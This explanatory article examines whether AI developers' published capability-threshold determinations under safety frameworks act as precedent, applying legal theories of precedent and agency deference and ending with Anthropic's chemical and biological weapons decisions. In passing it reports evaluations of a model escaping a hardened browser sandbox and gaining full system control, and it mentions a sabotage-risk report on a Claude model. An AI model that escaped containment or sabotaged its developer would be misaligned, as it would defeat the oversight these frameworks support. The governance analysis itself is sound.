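# Published Threshold Decisions as Precedent in AI Safety Frameworks

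## Safety frameworks, thresholds and published decisions

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection each one requires. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted something similar by early 2026. By then, legislators in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these frameworks for their own rules.

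Developers write most of a framework before the models it covers exist. When a new model arrives, someone has to decide whether it has one of the abilities the framework describes, and the developer normally publishes that decision with at least part of the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both call such a decision a "determination", and OpenAI also uses the word for decisions on whether safeguards are good enough.

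### From threat to safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, published by an association of leading developers, lays out the trade-offs between several ways to separate tolerable models from dangerous ones. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A developer could instead limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate such figures. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do that would pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. A capability is easier to test for than a probability, but these thresholds are written in ordinary words, and the Forum says that how to determine whether a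 model has crossed one is still an open question.

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons show the usual sequence, in which a capability threshold follows from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with an AI model's help. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the threat is terrorists without state backing who use a known kind of weapon. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The next level, Critical, covers among other things a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

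OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If doubt remains, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI makes the determination by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes the scores and how far the tests can be trusted. If the finding is High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. If the finding is Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar order. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels,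 and the process ends in a "Risk Acceptance Determination".

Anthropic has weakened the "then" half of this if-then structure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a further motive, which is that a developer facing very costly safeguards or a pause on reaching a threshold has a reason not to declare that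 it has reached it.

Determinations still have consequences under the new text. For instance, a finding that Anthropic's models had automated AI research would commit the company to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to submit its risk reporting to an outside reviewer. But less depends on the finding than before, which has presumably removed some of the pressure to read thresholds narrowly.

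### What "significantly help" leaves to the reader

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A hypothetical trial shows how many ways "significantly help" can be read. A developer gives a difficult but harmless laboratory problem to several groups of a hundred people and counts how many in each group produce a workable plan. Among biology graduates, 10 succeed with a library and a search engine, 20 with a chatbot from 2023, and 30 with the new model. Among experienced researchers, 70 succeed without the new model and 72 with it.

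Whether the new model significantly helps depends on the baseline, the user and the size of effect that counts as significant. The model triples the number of graduates who succeed compared with the search engine, but raises it by only half compared with the old chatbot. It does almost nothing for experienced researchers. Someone who settles on graduates and the search engine still has to decide how large an effect is enough, since 70 graduates in 100 fail even with the new model. Two careful people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the model significantly helps, and a bigger trial would not resolve their disagreement.

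Developers make some of these choices in the text of their frameworks. For known weapons, Anthropic names the user but no baseline. For novel weapons, its footnotes set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023 and describe the user as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. OpenAI defines its novice and sets the baseline at 2021. In the invented trial, a 2021 baseline would mean comparing with the search engine and a 2023 baseline with the chatbot, so the same results would look twice as impressive under the 2021 baseline (20 extra successes against 10). On biological and chemical weapons, neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic does give a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether AI progress runs at double its expected rate. It has revised that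 wording twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Reached, not reached, not ruled out

OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions in 2026 include an example of each finding a developer can make. The company assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, below the Critical threshold. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a newer model, Astra. It tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, without finding that the model had reached the threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The August decision was a precautionary determination, which applies a threshold's safeguards while leaving open whether the model has reached it. Anthropic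 had made one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

A developer that takes on the burden of proof has reason to treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot show that the model is below it, even though this does not prove that the model has crossed. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. OpenAI's framework does not include a finding of "cannot rule out". Its advisers may conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. But the company undertook to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination.

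This is a sensible way to handle danger, but it is much less useful as a guide to what the threshold means. Later readers can infer from "reached" that the threshold is no higher than this model's abilities, and from "not reached" that it is somewhere above them. They can infer neither from "not ruled out", and they can't tell why the developer was unsure. The developer may understand what the threshold requires but not yet know what the model can do, or it may have all its results and be unsure whether 30 graduates in 100 amounts to significant help. Further testing can resolve the first kind of doubt, but the second depends on the choice of baseline, which testing cannot settle.

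In August OpenAI attributed its doubt to preliminary evaluations, which suggests that it was mainly unsure about the model. It quoted the threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", without saying how many systems that would take or how well defended they would have to be. Later readers can learn from such a decision that the company treated evidence of a certain strength as enough for caution when applying the rule, but they can't learn where the threshold lies.

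### What a published determination contains

Developers publish threshold decisions mainly in announcements, system cards and risk reports. Announcements, such as the two on Astra, are the quickest. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, gives test results in more detail. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) repeats that the model is its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI amended that card after publication, on 22 and 29 September, to add newer alignment results and a section on a product built on the model. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess its public models and some internal ones together, and in which it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds. Because these reports do not coincide with model releases, a finding may first appear in a system card and then again months later in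 a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes other decisions on its page of policy updates, where it released a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

A full determination would include the text of the rule, the developer's interpretation of it, the evidence, the conclusion, and any open questions. *Path to Astra* comes close to this, and in it OpenAI quotes both conditions under which a model counts as Critical. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

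Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it found a way to go from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system to full control. OpenAI concluded that the model "meets the critical threshold". It left fuller test results to the system card, and a new round of attempts to defeat the safeguards was still under way.

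The interpretation of the rule is the least detailed part of the announcement. OpenAI only paraphrases the first condition near the top, writing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase omits "critical" and "of all severity levels", and "without a person guiding each step" is arguably easier to satisfy than "without human intervention". OpenAI does not explain why a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine count as "many" critical systems, or whether an expert setting up the task counts as human intervention. The conclusion may well be right. However, someone using the announcement to judge the next model would know which results were sufficient but not which were necessary.

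The frameworks do little to prevent such gaps. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations and its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and Anthropic commits to publishing its reasoning and conclusions about each threat. Neither expressly promises to explain how it interpreted the threshold's wording.

### Who decides and who interprets

Anthropic's subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board's members, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add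 little to the risk other developers already create.

Section 4 of the policy lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the officer's duties. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report may publish their disagreement but cannot overturn the decision. The yearly third-party compliance check covers only procedure.

OpenAI's framework does not name anyone to interpret its thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results, assesses the model's level and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can do so without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board may reverse a decision. In practice, the group interprets the threshold each time it assesses a model, and leadership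 can accept or reject that interpretation. The framework does give the group the final say on whether it covers a given model. It is disputed who does the assessment work below the group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's response that the team remains.

Both companies can also change the wording of their frameworks instead of interpreting it. At Anthropic, the two people who make the determinations propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic settled a question of interpretation this way in version 3.4. Staff had asked, in effect, whether the threshold for automated research would be met if AI progress held steady or slowed overall but was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic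 amended the policy to say that it would not.

At OpenAI, a proposed amendment goes through the advisory group to leadership. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. Both Astra announcements apply the April 2025 thresholds.

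Neither policy has a rule on how much weight a past interpretation should carry. Anthropic comes closest, but only for safeguards. Once a Risk Report has described a protection, the company commits to keeping its practice consistent with the description or reporting noteworthy changes. It makes no similar commitment about thresholds. Suppose that, in the hypothetical trial, its officer settled on graduates, a search engine and a tripling of successes as the measure of significant help. No clause expressly requires the officer to use the same measure again or to disclose having dropped it. This leaves open whether the choice still carries over to the next model.

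## When a past decision fixes the meaning of a rule

People can generally change their minds unless somebody has relied on their earlier choice, but institutions often give their past decisions more weight. In common law systems, which began in England, judges must generally follow the rulings of higher courts even when they think those rulings were mistaken. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made, such as able judges and full argument, give others good reason to believe that it was correct. It has practical authority if it partly determines what the law is, so that later courts have to take it into account whether or not it was correct.

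A developer's decision about a threshold can easily have theoretical authority, since the people who made it usually helped write the rule and know the model better than any outsider. For the decision to have practical authority, the developer would have to follow it, distinguish it or openly depart from it when next applying the same rule, which would make the decision a precedent.

### Which part of a decision counts

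Most court cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and disagree only about what happened. A court sets a precedent when it settles a disputed point of law. A similar distinction applies to threshold decisions. A finding that 30 graduates in 100 succeeded with a model's help applies only to that model, but a finding that 30 in 100 amounts to significant help interprets the rule and could carry over to any model.

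Lawyers separate a precedent's *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the point of law, from *obiter dicta*, the other views that the judges express. Only the ratio binds later courts. Judges rarely mark the ratio, so later readers have to work it out and can disagree about how general it is. In a British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. The ruling could be read as covering only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Readers of OpenAI's decision on Astra face a similar choice about how broadly to interpret "critical systems".

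Lamond uses a dispute over a trust to illustrate what later courts may do with a precedent. A trustee, who holds property on someone else's behalf, wrongly gives it to a person who accepts it in good faith and pays nothing. The court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must give the property back. A later court must follow that ruling if the same facts come up again. But if the next recipient has already used the property as security for a loan, the court may distinguish the precedent, ruling that recipients who paid nothing must give the property back unless they relied on the gift to their detriment.

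A court that distinguishes a precedent must keep all the conditions of the old ruling and only add to them, and the new ruling must still produce the old result in the old case. The later court therefore can't exempt recipients who acted in good faith, because the original recipient did too. To exempt them, it would have to overrule the precedent, which means declaring it wrong and ending its force. Only some courts have that power, and they usually require more than ordinary disagreement with the precedent. But any court may distinguish a precedent, even when the lowest court is applying a ruling of the highest.

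Philosophers disagree about what binds the later court. Joseph Raz and others hold that a precedent lays down a rule, which later courts have a limited power to narrow. This fits the special status of the ratio, but it makes distinguishing look strange, since it lets lower courts rewrite higher courts' rules. Stephen Perry and Michael Moore hold that later courts are bound by the principles that justify the decision. That would explain why judges give such lengthy reasons, but in practice courts distinguish precedents on any good ground, even one unrelated to the original justification.

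On Lamond's own view, the ratio records which facts the court thought sufficient for the outcome, given everything on the other side in that case. Later courts must treat that weighing as correct, but they may ask whether new facts change the balance. One worry is that a judge who dislikes a precedent can always find some difference between two cases. Lamond answers that the difference has to strengthen the argument against the earlier outcome. If the first case was about a painting and the second is about a house, the judge needs to explain why houses deserve other treatment. Larry Alexander, a defender of the rule view, doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

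### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

Horty (2025), a philosopher at the University of Maryland, builds on Lamond's proposal in a formal theory called the reason model. In this theory, each decision ranks some reasons above others, and later decisions must be consistent with those rankings. Horty argues that people also reason this way outside the law, for instance when they decide how to apply a vague word.

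An invented case shows the steps. A university requires staff to keep "hazardous" substances in a locked store and does not define the word. Its safety officer has to decide about a bottle of solvent. Two facts favour calling it hazardous, namely that it is flammable and that it is toxic. Two facts count against, because the bottle is small and only trained staff enter the room. The officer rules that the solvent is hazardous because it is flammable. In doing so, she has ranked flammability above both opposing facts together:

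{flammable} > {small bottle, trained staff}

More generally, any set of reasons that includes her stated reason now outranks any set made up only of opposing facts from that case. She may decide a new case either way, as long as the resulting ranking does not contradict one she has already made.

A second bottle is flammable and small but not toxic, and students use the room. The officer must rule that it is hazardous, because calling it safe would mean ranking small size above flammability, and her first decision ranked flammability higher. A third bottle is also flammable and small, but it sits inside a sealed instrument that nobody can open. She may rule that the seal outweighs flammability, because she has never compared the two. That decision would distinguish the first one and add a new ranking to the record. Horty proves that this method is equivalent to the older account, in which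 courts may narrow a rule only within the two limits that apply in the trust case. Raz developed that account from the work of A. W. B. Simpson.

The result model, a simpler theory, ignores the stated reason. It requires the same outcome only when the new case is at least as strong as the old one in every respect, which lawyers call reasoning *a fortiori*. Under this model, the precedent would not cover the second bottle, because it is not toxic. Because the officer gave flammability as her reason, her decision covers far more bottles than a verdict alone would have. Similarly, if a developer published test results and a conclusion without saying which results were enough, its decision would govern only models that at least match the earlier one in every respect.

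Under the result model, a finding that one AI model reached a threshold also decides the question for every stronger model, but a finding that it did not reach the threshold decides the question only for weaker ones. If each model is more capable than the last, the developer is less likely to be assessing a weaker model next. A finding that the threshold was not reached can therefore constrain the decision on a stronger model only through the reason the developer gave for it.

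Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with three lawsuits. In the first, the plaintiff wins. In the second, the plaintiff has a stronger case, with more factors in favour and fewer against, but loses. By *a fortiori* reasoning, the third case should go to the plaintiff because of the first and to the defendant because of the second. So an unexplained departure from precedent does more damage than the loss of one precedent, because the next decision-maker can cite authority for either answer.

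Both models are simpler than a real threshold decision. The officer's facts were either present or absent, and she knew which outcome each one favored. Test scores come in degrees, and Horty needs a refined version of the ranking to handle such facts. A developer's staff may also disagree about whether a result is relevant to the threshold.

### Agencies that interpret their own rules

US federal agencies are more like AI developers than judges are, because agencies write detailed regulations and policies, interpret them and apply them to particular cases, while judges mostly interpret rules that someone else wrote. However, courts can review what agencies do.

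The Federal Communications Commission enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts. For years the Commission and its staff indicated that a single passing swear word would not break the ban. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore during the Golden Globe awards, the Commission ruled that one use could be enough to break it and that any earlier interpretation to the contrary was "no longer good law". It imposed no penalty, because its existing precedent would have permitted the broadcast. It later applied the new reading to two Fox broadcasts, but an appeals court set that decision aside because the Commission had explained it badly.

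In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the Federal Communications Commission. It held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and may not depart from a policy silently. The agency needs good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The Commission met this standard largely because it had been open about the change. It had also argued that one of the Fox broadcasts would have violated even the old policy, but the Court found this less convincing and called it an "unnecessary detour".

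An agency can only change a position that it has taken. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration had published guidance on how to apply for authorisation and then judged their applications by other criteria. An appeals court agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the justices thought the lower court had been too eager to find a definite position in ambiguous guidance full of caveats. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) also highlights the opinion's point that a mere belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance.

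US courts have also had to decide how far to defer to an agency's reading of its own rules. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in 1982. His case depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant" under a regulation of the Department of Veterans Affairs. An appeals court found both sides' readings reasonable and accepted the department's. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this practice of deference but restricted it, and sent Kisor's case back to be reconsidered.

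Under *Kisor*, a court should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is still ambiguous after the court has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation, and only if the reading is reasonable. The reading must be the agency's official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect "fair and considered judgment", which rules out positions adopted for convenience in a lawsuit. Courts should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises people, and Justice Elena Kagan noted that the Court had only rarely deferred to a reading that conflicted with an earlier one. An agency that keeps changing its interpretation therefore has a much weaker claim to deference. In 2024 the Court abandoned a related form of deference, to agencies' readings of statutes, but did not overrule *Kisor*.

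Kisor's lawyers argued that deference tempts agencies to write vague rules and fill in the meaning later as it suits them. Kagan replied, in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, that nobody had produced real evidence of this. She added that clear rules are easier to comply with, and that a vague rule lets a future administration interpret it differently. Her reply is weaker for a company's voluntary framework, because clarity still helps the company's staff but no rival administration will later interpret the text.

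The weight of a statement also depends on who made it. In the Fox case, the Commission pointed out that its earlier tolerance of single swear words rested on staff rulings and its own dicta, and that it had never held such words acceptable. No-action letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) make this limit explicit. A company describes a planned transaction, and SEC staff reply that, on those facts, they would not recommend enforcement action. The letter does not bind the commissioners or the courts, and the staff can later withdraw it or change their position. Lawyers still study these letters closely because they show how the people who bring most cases understand the rules. A blog post or system card by a developer's technical staff may have a similar status if the leadership has not adopted its reading of a threshold.

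### Conduct as evidence of meaning

Parties to a contract sometimes settle what a term means by how they act, without anyone ruling on it. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for commercial transactions, allows courts to interpret a contract using the parties' "course of performance". This applies when the contract calls for repeated performance and one party accepts the other's conduct, or lets it pass, while knowing about it and having a chance to object. If a builder orders monthly loads of "clean" gravel and accepts six loads containing two per cent silt without complaint, a court could conclude that gravel with two per cent silt is "clean" under that contract.

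If the contract had set a limit of one per cent, that express term would prevail over the conduct in interpreting the contract, although the six deliveries might still show that the builder had waived the limit. Conduct helps most in interpreting vague words, such as "significantly" in a capability threshold.

Treaty law has a similar doctrine. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account later practice in applying a treaty if that practice establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. Practice has also shaped how the United Nations Charter is read. For most Security Council decisions, the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which sounds as if all five must vote in favour. But the Council has long accepted that an abstention does not block a decision, and the International Court of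 Justice upheld that practice in 1971.

Both doctrines depend on another party that could have objected to the conduct. The builder could have rejected the gravel, and the states on the Council could have protested. A developer that applies its own framework has no such counterparty. If it treats three models in a row as below a threshold, the pattern is evidence of how it reads the threshold, but nobody has agreed to that reading by keeping quiet. Outsiders may not have had enough information to object.

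A private body can adopt an explicit rule of precedent. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, has such a rule in its charter. Past decisions have "precedential value", and the Board should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. This rule is weaker than a lower court's duty to follow a higher court, since the Board can be persuaded otherwise. Meta writes the content policies, and the Board interprets them when it decides a case. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders who make the final determinations also help rewrite the thresholds, so a rule like the Board's would depend more on their self-restraint.

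### Should past decisions bind?

Predictability is the usual argument for precedent. Lamond prefers the term replicability, which means that an informed outsider can estimate how the next decision will go. This would help engineers who have to build safeguards before a model is ready, and anyone outside the company trying to prepare for the model. But the benefit has to be weighed against the harm of keeping a bad interpretation, and people's expectations can't justify the practice by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that such a justification is circular, because people are entitled to expect an institution to follow its past decisions only if it has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to. The institution can also announce at any time that it will stop. Even so, the argument from predictability keeps much of its force, because an announced change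 disrupts planning much less than a silent one.

Equal treatment is a reason to follow an earlier decision where the law allowed more than one answer and the court picked one, but not where the court was wrong. If a court wrongly let one person keep some property, the next person has no claim to the same windfall. Threshold words such as "significantly help" often allow more than one reasonable reading, so a developer that sticks to its first reasonable choice loses little accuracy. Models have no right to equal treatment, but the people exposed to their risks have an interest in the developer not applying a looser standard to the model worth the most money.

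When developers write their own rules, the most important argument for binding decisions is that they restrain self-serving interpretation. A developer that reads a threshold narrowly to avoid expensive safeguards will find that reading harder to defend if it published a broader one before it knew whether a valuable model would cross the threshold. The restraint is only partial. A developer could make its first reading narrow, and because every model differs from the last, it can always find some basis for distinguishing a new one. But if it has to publish the distinction, critics can ask, following Lamond, whether the difference makes the model less dangerous.

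The main argument against precedent in such a young field is that it preserves early mistakes. Developers make their first decisions with the crudest tests and the least experience of hard cases. Courts can correct old mistakes by overruling them, and the standard in *Fox* is even more lenient, since an agency may change course whenever it has good reasons and admits the change. A developer under a similar duty could correct an early mistake by explaining the change.

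A precedent about what a rule means can stay useful when the facts change, because it doesn't settle the facts. If a developer decides that 30 successes in 100 amount to significant help, it still has to test whether the next model reaches 30. Critics who say the facts change too fast for old decisions to be useful have a stronger case when the change undermines the interpretation itself, such as when a 2021 baseline no longer resembles the tools that anyone uses. The developer should then amend the text, where everyone can see the change.

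The hardest objection to answer is that precedent discourages candour. In the reason model, a stated reason binds more widely than a bare verdict. A developer that wants freedom in later decisions therefore has a motive to publish its scores and conclusion without the interpretation, or to hedge everything, as in the e-cigarette guidance. Judges face the same consequence and still write long opinions, but that is part of their job, and they have no product to release. Requiring reasons in the framework and keeping the penalty for a change of mind low would both help. Developers would still have some motive for silence, since a public reversal is embarrassing even when it has no other consequences.

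These arguments favour a duty to acknowledge and explain departures from past decisions over treating those decisions as strictly binding. Such a duty would provide most of the predictability of binding precedent and some of its restraint, while allowing mistakes to be corrected.

### Four tests for a threshold decision

Whether a published decision has worked as a precedent depends on four questions.

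1. Did the developer decide the question or leave it open? A precautionary determination passes this test only if the developer also settled a point of interpretation on the way. Passing remarks count for little, as do staff statements that the leadership has not adopted.

2. Did it give a general reason? A general reason is one that another person could apply to a different model without making a further choice. "Tripling the success rate of graduates who have a search engine is significant help" would qualify, whereas a list of scores would not.

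3. Is the text of the rule still the same? After an amendment, an old reading survives only where the new wording leaves that point alone. An amendment may also write an earlier reading into the rule or reject it, so the changes themselves are evidence.

4. If the later decision departed from the earlier one, did the developer acknowledge and explain the departure? It may do so by distinguishing the earlier decision or by admitting that it now reads the rule differently. Where the two decisions agree, the match alone proves little, because the developer may have reached the same answer afresh. A later decision that cites the earlier reading and relies on it is much better evidence that the reading was binding.

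## Successive decisions: Anthropic on chemical and biological weapons

Between February 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic published a series of decisions on whether its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The decisions concern two thresholds, which the company now calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers new weapons, which could do more damage and take scarce expertise to develop. Anthropic reworded both thresholds during this period, so readers have to follow the changes in wording as closely as the decisions.

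### Far enough below the line

In the spring of 2025, the threshold for known weapons was called CBRN-3, because it also covered radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) worded it in two ways. In the main table, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. An appendix required only significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Taken literally, the appendix wording is much easier to satisfy, because it requires help with only one stage.

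The appendix compared what attackers could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of particular capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It planned to share this list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes but not with the public, so outside readers could not use the most exact version of the rule.

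Before Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2, it had to make a four-part written case that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways an attacker would misuse the model and provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get much useful help even from a version without safety training, and forecast how far the results would improve before the next round of tests. If the case failed, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, which meant applying ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model was still well short of the next threshold.

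Suppose the threshold for significant help in the hypothetical trial were 30 successes among 100 graduates. A model that led to 5 successes would be far enough below the threshold to be treated as not having crossed it. A model that led to 28 would also fall short, but Anthropic would have to treat it as having crossed the threshold because a slightly better prompt might raise the number to 30.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, though it showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after that launch to put stronger safeguards on its next frontier model, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected to improve them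 through use.

That model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic activated ASL-3, which combines filters against weapons-related answers with tighter security against theft of the model, but stated that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

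Anthropic gave two grounds for activating ASL-3, and they have different weight as precedent. Its announcement described a proactive choice, which the policy allowed because the company could always apply more protection than it was sure a model needed. Such a choice does not commit a developer to doing the same next time. Its longer report said that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, which made the safeguards compulsory under the policy. This second ground implies that nobody can show that a model with results like Opus 4's is far enough below the threshold, so later models with similar or stronger results would need the same safeguards.

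The company also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the policy, and Anthropic did not explain the difference. The model with 28 successes has not surpassed a threshold of 30, so Anthropic could remove that model's safeguards under the announcement, while the policy would still require them.

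Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed on ASL-2. It too had improved on Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic judged that its results "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". In October 2025 the company made a similar distinction, releasing the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 although the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, all its recent frontier models had the ASL-3 filters.

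These decisions are consistent with each other but do very little to interpret the threshold. Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had reached it. Anthropic did decide the question for Sonnet 4, but in its published reasons it mostly compared one model with another rather than with the threshold. Someone classifying the next model would know that Opus 4's results were worrying and that Sonnet 4's were not, but would have no way to place a model whose results fell between them.

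### Known weapons: from an open question to a default

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it narrowed the threshold for known weapons. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also removed the comparison with 2023 from this threshold but kept using it in its tests. The bigger change was to the burden of proof. Anthropic no longer had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, only to discuss whether it believed the model had crossed it.

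The first model with a system card under the new policy was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. In the model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes CB-1.

The results were mixed. More than a dozen experts tried to get help with weapons from the model and scored it from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. The model also beat the company's benchmarks on two long virology tasks and on a set of virology questions with images, where it scored 0.57 against an expert average of 0.22. But biologists with PhDs who used it to write a laboratory protocol averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, missing Anthropic's benchmark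 of fewer than 1.8. Groups using two older Claude models had averaged 5.6 and 6.6.

None of these tests involved the kind of person the threshold describes, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree. The participants were experts or had doctorates, and in the automated tests the model worked alone. Even with perfect results, Anthropic would have had to infer how much a new graduate could do with the model's help, and it does not say in the card how much help would be significant.

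Anthropic explained that it may analyse a model's crossing of a threshold in less detail when the necessary safeguards are in place, because the question is then "less load-bearing" for the overall risk. Mythos Preview received protections at least as strong as ASL-3, "as with other models with these properties". This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it leaves Anthropic little reason to interpret the rule. Courts also tend to leave a legal question undecided when the answer would not change the outcome.

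Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic again found it difficult to be fully confident about CB-1, but this time it chose to "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

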